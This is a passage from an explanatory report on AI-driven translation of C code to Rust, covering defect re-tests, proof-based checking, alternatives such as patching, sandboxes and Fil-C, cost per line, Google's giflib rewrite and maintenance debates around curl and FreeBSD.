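The re-test almost certainly missed defects too. To measure how many, Hassnain planted small bugs in working translations, for example by swapping one arithmetic operator for another. The scripts caught 91% of these bugs for one system, at least 42% for ACTOR, and only 20% for another system, where many of the missed bugs were in code that the inputs never reached.

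Other features of the study make the systems look worse than they may be. One system, FLOURINE, had correctly rejected all six of its faulty files, but its developers released them by mistake in place of the accepted versions. A language model also helped sort the defects. When a person independently labeled 12 of them, the person's labels differed from the model's on whether two should count.

Several of the systems date from 2024, and one used GPT-4o. Stronger models released since then would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But they would not fix a check that compares nothing, and if errors become rarer, weak tests will find even fewer of them.

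Newer models can also write better tests. Intel asked Claude Mythos Preview to generate equivalence tests for 68 C libraries from TRACTOR's second battery, using only public functions and avoiding undefined behavior. On average, the tests covered 88% of branches, the alternative paths a program can take at each decision. When Intel's translator used them for feedback, it did as well as with tests written by experts. None of the projects had more than 3,500 lines, and Intel expects larger ones to need a reliable way to divide up the code.

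However, coverage is an incomplete measure. A test that calls `buffer_append_n` to append five bytes of "hello" runs the faulty line but gets the right answer, because the text is five bytes long. The test would reveal the bug only if the byte count were less than five.

### Proof as a supplement to testing

A proof of equivalence would cover every input. Two TRACTOR teams are working toward such proofs, and Kim and colleagues' 486 proofs, described earlier, show that they are possible for some code. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* reports that these methods still work poorly on whole projects. A proof tool can also report success without having proved anything useful, as VERT's model checker shows.

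Galois is building a checking tool, CLEAR, that relies on Vellvm, a mathematical definition of the intermediate language in which Kim and colleagues compared programs. CLEAR is meant for concurrent programs, which run several tasks at once. Ordinary tests are weak for these programs because the result can depend on which task runs first. TRACTOR's first two batteries contain no concurrent programs, so they would not test CLEAR's main advantage.

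Galois describes CLEAR both as a testing tool that compares records of program runs and as a way to formally verify equivalence. It matters which CLEAR turns out to be, because comparing runs checks behaviour only in those runs. Galois gives no results for it yet.

The ForCLift project, led from Wisconsin–Madison, uses verified lifting, which combines a search for a cleaner version of a piece of code with a proof that it behaves the same as the original. A language model can propose candidates, and a wrong guess does no harm if the proof fails and the tool discards it. The team plans to work module by module because proving a whole program correct at once would be much harder.

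Verified lifting has worked in several narrower fields. But Alvin Cheung, one of the project's leaders, told Barrett-Wilt in 2025 that extending it to C and Rust was "still a complex and unsolved problem". At the time, the team was still developing the formal models of both languages that its proofs would need.

Two other ForCLift leaders, Somesh Jha and Varun Chandrasekaran, worked on SACTOR, one of the eleven systems in the re-test. SACTOR checks its translations with tests. Hassnain examined 34 of these translations and found defects in five, although SACTOR had accepted all five.

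## Whether to repair, isolate or rewrite C by hand instead

Organizations that depend on C can make it safer in other ways, most of which are older than TRACTOR. Wallach's slides list twelve, from training programmers to special hardware, under the heading "We've tried everything!" But several of these methods have improved recently, partly because of the language models that also made translation cheaper.

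### Finding and fixing the bugs in C

The Slashdot commenters who wanted AI to repair C code instead of translating it soon had some supporting evidence. In November, Google (2024) reported that OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service for open-source software, had found 26 new vulnerabilities using fuzz targets that language models had written or improved. A fuzz target is a small program that passes a fuzzer's generated inputs to the code under test. One of the vulnerabilities was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on.

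Repairs can also be quick. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-G1XC2M5V · cgif* (2026) reports a flaw that the company's AI model, Claude, found in cgif, a C library for GIF images. Anthropic told the maintainer on January 19, 2026, and a patch came out the same day. A repair like this leaves the interface and the rest of the code unchanged and doesn't require anyone to learn Rust, so it is much more practical than translation for a flaw that has already been found.

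The usual reply is that the next change to the C code can introduce a new bug. Google (2024) objected that repeated patching leaves users exposed to undiscovered flaws, and that bug-finding tools don't address the underlying cause.

The small C library giflib has read GIF images since 1989, and its developers call it "very mature, stable" code that needs only "occasional very minor bugfixes". Yet an earlier patch introduced a write past the end of a buffer, according to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*. Fixes also take time to reach users. *CVE-2026-26740*, a page on the flaw from the Linux distribution Debian, lists three releases as vulnerable and only the development branches as fixed.

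Supporters of repair can answer that AI could check every new change before release. That would help, but the checking would never end, and nobody could be sure it had caught everything. Halide Compression's *Introducing wpd* (2026) makes this point about libwebp, a C library for WebP images. Halide's developers write that fuzzing has probably made libwebp safer but has not "solved" its memory safety. They have a competing product to promote, but attackers did exploit a memory error in libwebp in 2023.

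### Containing or trapping the errors

Some defenses are meant to make memory errors in C code harmless without removing them. A sandbox runs risky code with so few permissions that an attacker who takes it over can do little. Chrome has one, "and yet, security issues still happen", as Wallach puts it. Sandboxes can also slow a program down. 何 reports that when Google removed the sandboxes around its GIF decoding, its slowest requests became faster.

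Other defenses are built into the processor. With memory tagging, the processor gives each block of memory and the pointers to it a matching four-bit tag, and halts the program if a write crosses into memory with a different tag. Apple ships this in the iPhone 17 and in Macs with the M5 chip. Four bits allow only sixteen tags, so two blocks sometimes share a tag, and the processor can miss a write that strays from one into the other. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is more precise because each pointer includes the bounds of the memory it can access.

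Wallach responds to both by asking what happens to "all the legacy computers in the world". This is a serious objection for the Department of Defense, which keeps equipment for decades. The hardware still has some use, though, and Wallach suggests that tagged memory or pointers with limits might also help against attacks such as Spectre, which safe Rust does not stop.

The objection does not apply to Fil-C, which is a compiler. Kožar (2026) explains in *I want extern "fil-c"* that Fil-C rebuilds C and C++ programs with run-time checks and a garbage collector, often with little or no change to the source. A memory error then stops the program before an attacker can exploit the error. Of all the alternatives, Fil-C comes closest to what TRACTOR promises, and it needs no guesses about what the programmer meant.

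Fil-C's protection slows programs down, however, and it relies on garbage collection, which many C programs were written to avoid. Code built with Fil-C also can't link directly with ordinary C libraries, so a developer has to rebuild everything the program depends on. A related project has already adapted more than 100 packages. Kožar would like to combine the two approaches by moving speed-critical code to Rust and letting it call the remaining C through Fil-C. Nobody has built the bridge this needs. Kožar suggests starting with one that passes only simple values, copied data and handles that the other side cannot inspect.

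Tagging, CHERI and Fil-C all turn a memory error into a crash, which can itself be a serious failure. Safe Rust does not prevent every crash either. Wallach's slides mention a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, after Rust code called `unwrap()` on a missing value, which stops the program.

### New code in Rust, old code by hand

Google's Android team has the best evidence for a more gradual approach. Vander Stoep (2025), who works on Android, reported that memory errors made up less than 20% of the system's vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. According to Google figures repeated by the software vendor Curtail, the share was 76% in 2019, and the yearly number of these vulnerabilities fell from 223 to fewer than 50. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without translating the old code en masse.

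Vander Stoep also found about a thousand times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Android's Rust than in its C and C++. The exact ratio means little because the Rust figure is based on a single potential flaw in about five million lines, but the difference is much too large to be luck. Even so, Rust's standard libraries have contained memory errors. Microsoft's Bae (2026) describes them in *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, including some that let entirely safe Rust code trigger undefined behavior.

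Google argued in a September 2024 post that vulnerabilities become rarer as code ages, because people keep finding and fixing them, so most of the danger lies in new code. That is a reason to leave old code alone. If Google is right, TRACTOR targets the C with the fewest remaining flaws per line. Translating that C would also produce new code. Safe Rust would prevent memory errors in it, but not the behavioral mistakes that Hassnain found in translations from all eleven systems.

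The argument from age is weaker for software that nobody examines, because flaws don't disappear by themselves. An old military program with few users may still have most of its flaws. The Android strategy wouldn't do much for a finished system either. Android improved because its developers add so much code each year that the old C and C++ matter less and less. Giflib's overflow came from a change to the code, so the case fits the argument from age better than it first seems to.

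Developers can also replace only the most exposed C by hand. In his slides, Wallach suggests starting with parsers while full automation is out of reach. Parsers turn untrusted input, such as a PDF file, into a program's internal data, and Wallach says that handwritten ones are "(arguably)" the source of 80% of published vulnerabilities in C and C++. If that is even roughly true, replacing them would bring most of the benefit of translating everything.

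Google has done this in the modem of its Pixel phones, where a Rust library now handles DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* says engineers also added Rust to the modem's existing build system, because linking in separately built Rust libraries would have caused conflicts as more were added.

A rewrite by hand can also improve on the original. In its developers' own benchmarks, Halide's WebP decoder, wpd, is 1.19 times as fast as libwebp on lossy images and 2.74 times as fast on lossless ones, using one thread. The developers credit better algorithms, which a translator that faithfully follows the C would be unlikely to introduce.

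### What a line of Rust costs

Handwritten Rust is expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Schesch and Ernst report that ACTOR's translations cost $1.97 per thousand lines of Rust, or about a fifth of a cent per line. By these figures, writing Rust by hand costs about half a million times as much as translating with ACTOR.

Two other projects fall in between. *The Great Refactor* (Bradley and Sastry) proposes using AI to rewrite widely used open-source libraries whose maintainers lack resources. The project aims to convert 100 million lines by 2030 and is seeking $100 million, according to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article. The other project is a rewrite of curl, a C program and library for transferring data over the internet. Somebody used AI agents to produce this version, which has 340,000 lines of Rust, for a claimed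 $8,600. Curl's lead developer discusses it in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026).

| Project | Cost per 1,000 lines | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting by hand | $1,000,000 | industry estimate cited by Wallach |
| The Great Refactor | $1,000 | funding sought for AI-assisted conversion |
| curl in Rust | about $25 | claimed spending |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | about $11 | model fees |
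| ACTOR with Kiro | $1.97 | model fees |

ACTOR's figures cover translation and the agent's own tests, but not the work of the people who must read the Rust, correct it and decide whether to trust it. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* reports that developers needed 4.5 hours on average to finish translations that had failed some tests, even with the translator's help. In Intel's libgit2 trial, the developer's eight hours would have cost far more than the model fees.

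Suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and reads 200 lines in that time. Review would then add $500 per thousand lines, about 250 times ACTOR's fees with Kiro. Automated translation would still cost far less than the estimate for rewriting by hand, but nearly all of that cost would be review. Rust that is easier to review, or better evidence that it matches the C, could therefore save a great deal, while a cheaper model would save almost nothing.

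### Google's replacement of giflib

In 2026 Google had a model write most of a Rust version of giflib while engineers supervised, an approach between automatic translation and rewriting by hand. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to reduce the risk from C libraries that the company's software depends on.

Two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, gave about 3,000 lines of C to the company's Gemini model and asked for equivalent Rust. They kept the original function names so that existing C programs could still call the library. Gemini's first version had problems with memory ownership and how long pointers stayed valid, particularly where Rust and C met, and people had to correct those parts.

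Gemini then repeatedly repaired the code while the engineers compared it with the original. Both versions decoded more than 30 million real GIF files, and the resulting images had to match bit for bit. The team also ran a differential fuzzer on both versions for six days, testing 200 million inputs.

The fuzzer exposed an unusual case that the C decompression code handled wrongly, as well as the overflow from the earlier patch. Outside researchers later reported the overflow publicly, but Google had already switched its own systems to the Rust version and was not affected. The Rust library ran about as fast as the C one, and Google trusted it enough to remove the sandbox.

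This is the most convincing replacement of C by AI-written Rust so far, because a large company runs the result on untrusted files. It is also a favorable case, since the library is small and its output is easy to compare. Few owners of old software have 30 million sample inputs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) concludes that AI translations still need human oversight.

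Other developers have worked in much the same way. The company Runtime Verification copied a piece of parsing code from the Linux kernel, rewrote it in safe Rust behind the same C interface, and fuzzed the two versions against each other. It documented every place where the Rust departs from the C so that reviewers can check each one directly. According to Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust*, the Ladybird web browser's developers moved one component to Rust with hundreds of small prompts, stopping often to clean up.

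### Who would maintain the translation

At least two Rust versions of curl appeared in 2026, and Stenberg was not impressed by them. "Writing code *once* was never the big deal", Stenberg wrote that November. The models had trained on curl's source for years, and they had excellent documentation and thousands of tests to work from. In the three weeks or so that agents took to produce one of the rewrites, curl's own developers made over 300 changes, including more than 200 bug fixes that the Rust version lacks.

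Stenberg also doubts that the language matters much for curl's security. Of the 81 vulnerabilities the project had confirmed so far in 2026, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14, or 17%. Wallach cites a far higher figure, 70%, for Chrome and Windows, so the benefit of translation must vary greatly between programs. The count doesn't measure how serious each flaw was, though. One reader replied that 17% was a good reason to switch, and that developers may also avoid useful changes because C makes them risky. Stenberg answered that curl had never held back a feature because of the language.

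The complaint about missing fixes applies to a translation made by outsiders. If curl's own team adopted a translation and stopped working on the C version, the translation would have no original to keep up with. Wallach recognizes that TRACTOR must persuade teams to do this, which he says "requires evidence" that the two programs are equivalent. But such evidence would not persuade Stenberg, who doesn't believe in rewrites into any language and prefers constant small improvements.

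The FreeBSD developers had practical objections that a perfect translation would not remove either. FreeBSD builds its kernel and basic programs together from one collection of source code, which has traditionally included the compiler. Alan Somers, who wanted to allow Rust, estimated that adding it would double the build time. According to Brockmeier, Poul-Henning Kamp complained that FreeBSD's copy of Perl had fallen further and further behind the version everyone else used. Kamp expected the same to happen with Rust.

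A few days after news of TRACTOR revived the argument, Somers posted a demonstration that included old FreeBSD programs rewritten in Rust. It left out Rust libraries that C programs could call, and kernel modules, which Somers described as "too hard". Kamp thought the demonstration was awesome but objected that Rust would inconvenience everyone who builds the system, for the benefit of a few dozen developers. Kamp preferred to distribute Rust programs as separate packages. The discussion ended without a decision.

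Wallach expects Rust to make maintenance cheaper, because the code would be better organized and Rust's popularity makes programmers easier to hire. Galois likewise promises output that people "can easily maintain". Neither has yet shown this with a translated program maintained for several years. Somebody also has to pay for maintenance. The Trifecta Tech Foundation, which maintains Rust replacements for several common C libraries, receives €40,000 a year from Google. *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor* (Jonkers, 2026) calls such maintenance "notoriously difficult to fund".

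Some teams do abandon their old code. Bun (2026), which makes a popular JavaScript toolkit, relied heavily on a Claude model to move its software to Rust from Zig, another language without Rust's guarantees. Bun belongs to Anthropic, which sells Claude. When the million-line change appeared, a poster in the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers* asked, "who's going to fix the bugs?" Bun still has the developers who knew the old version, but the owners of an old military program may have nobody who knows either the C or the Rust.
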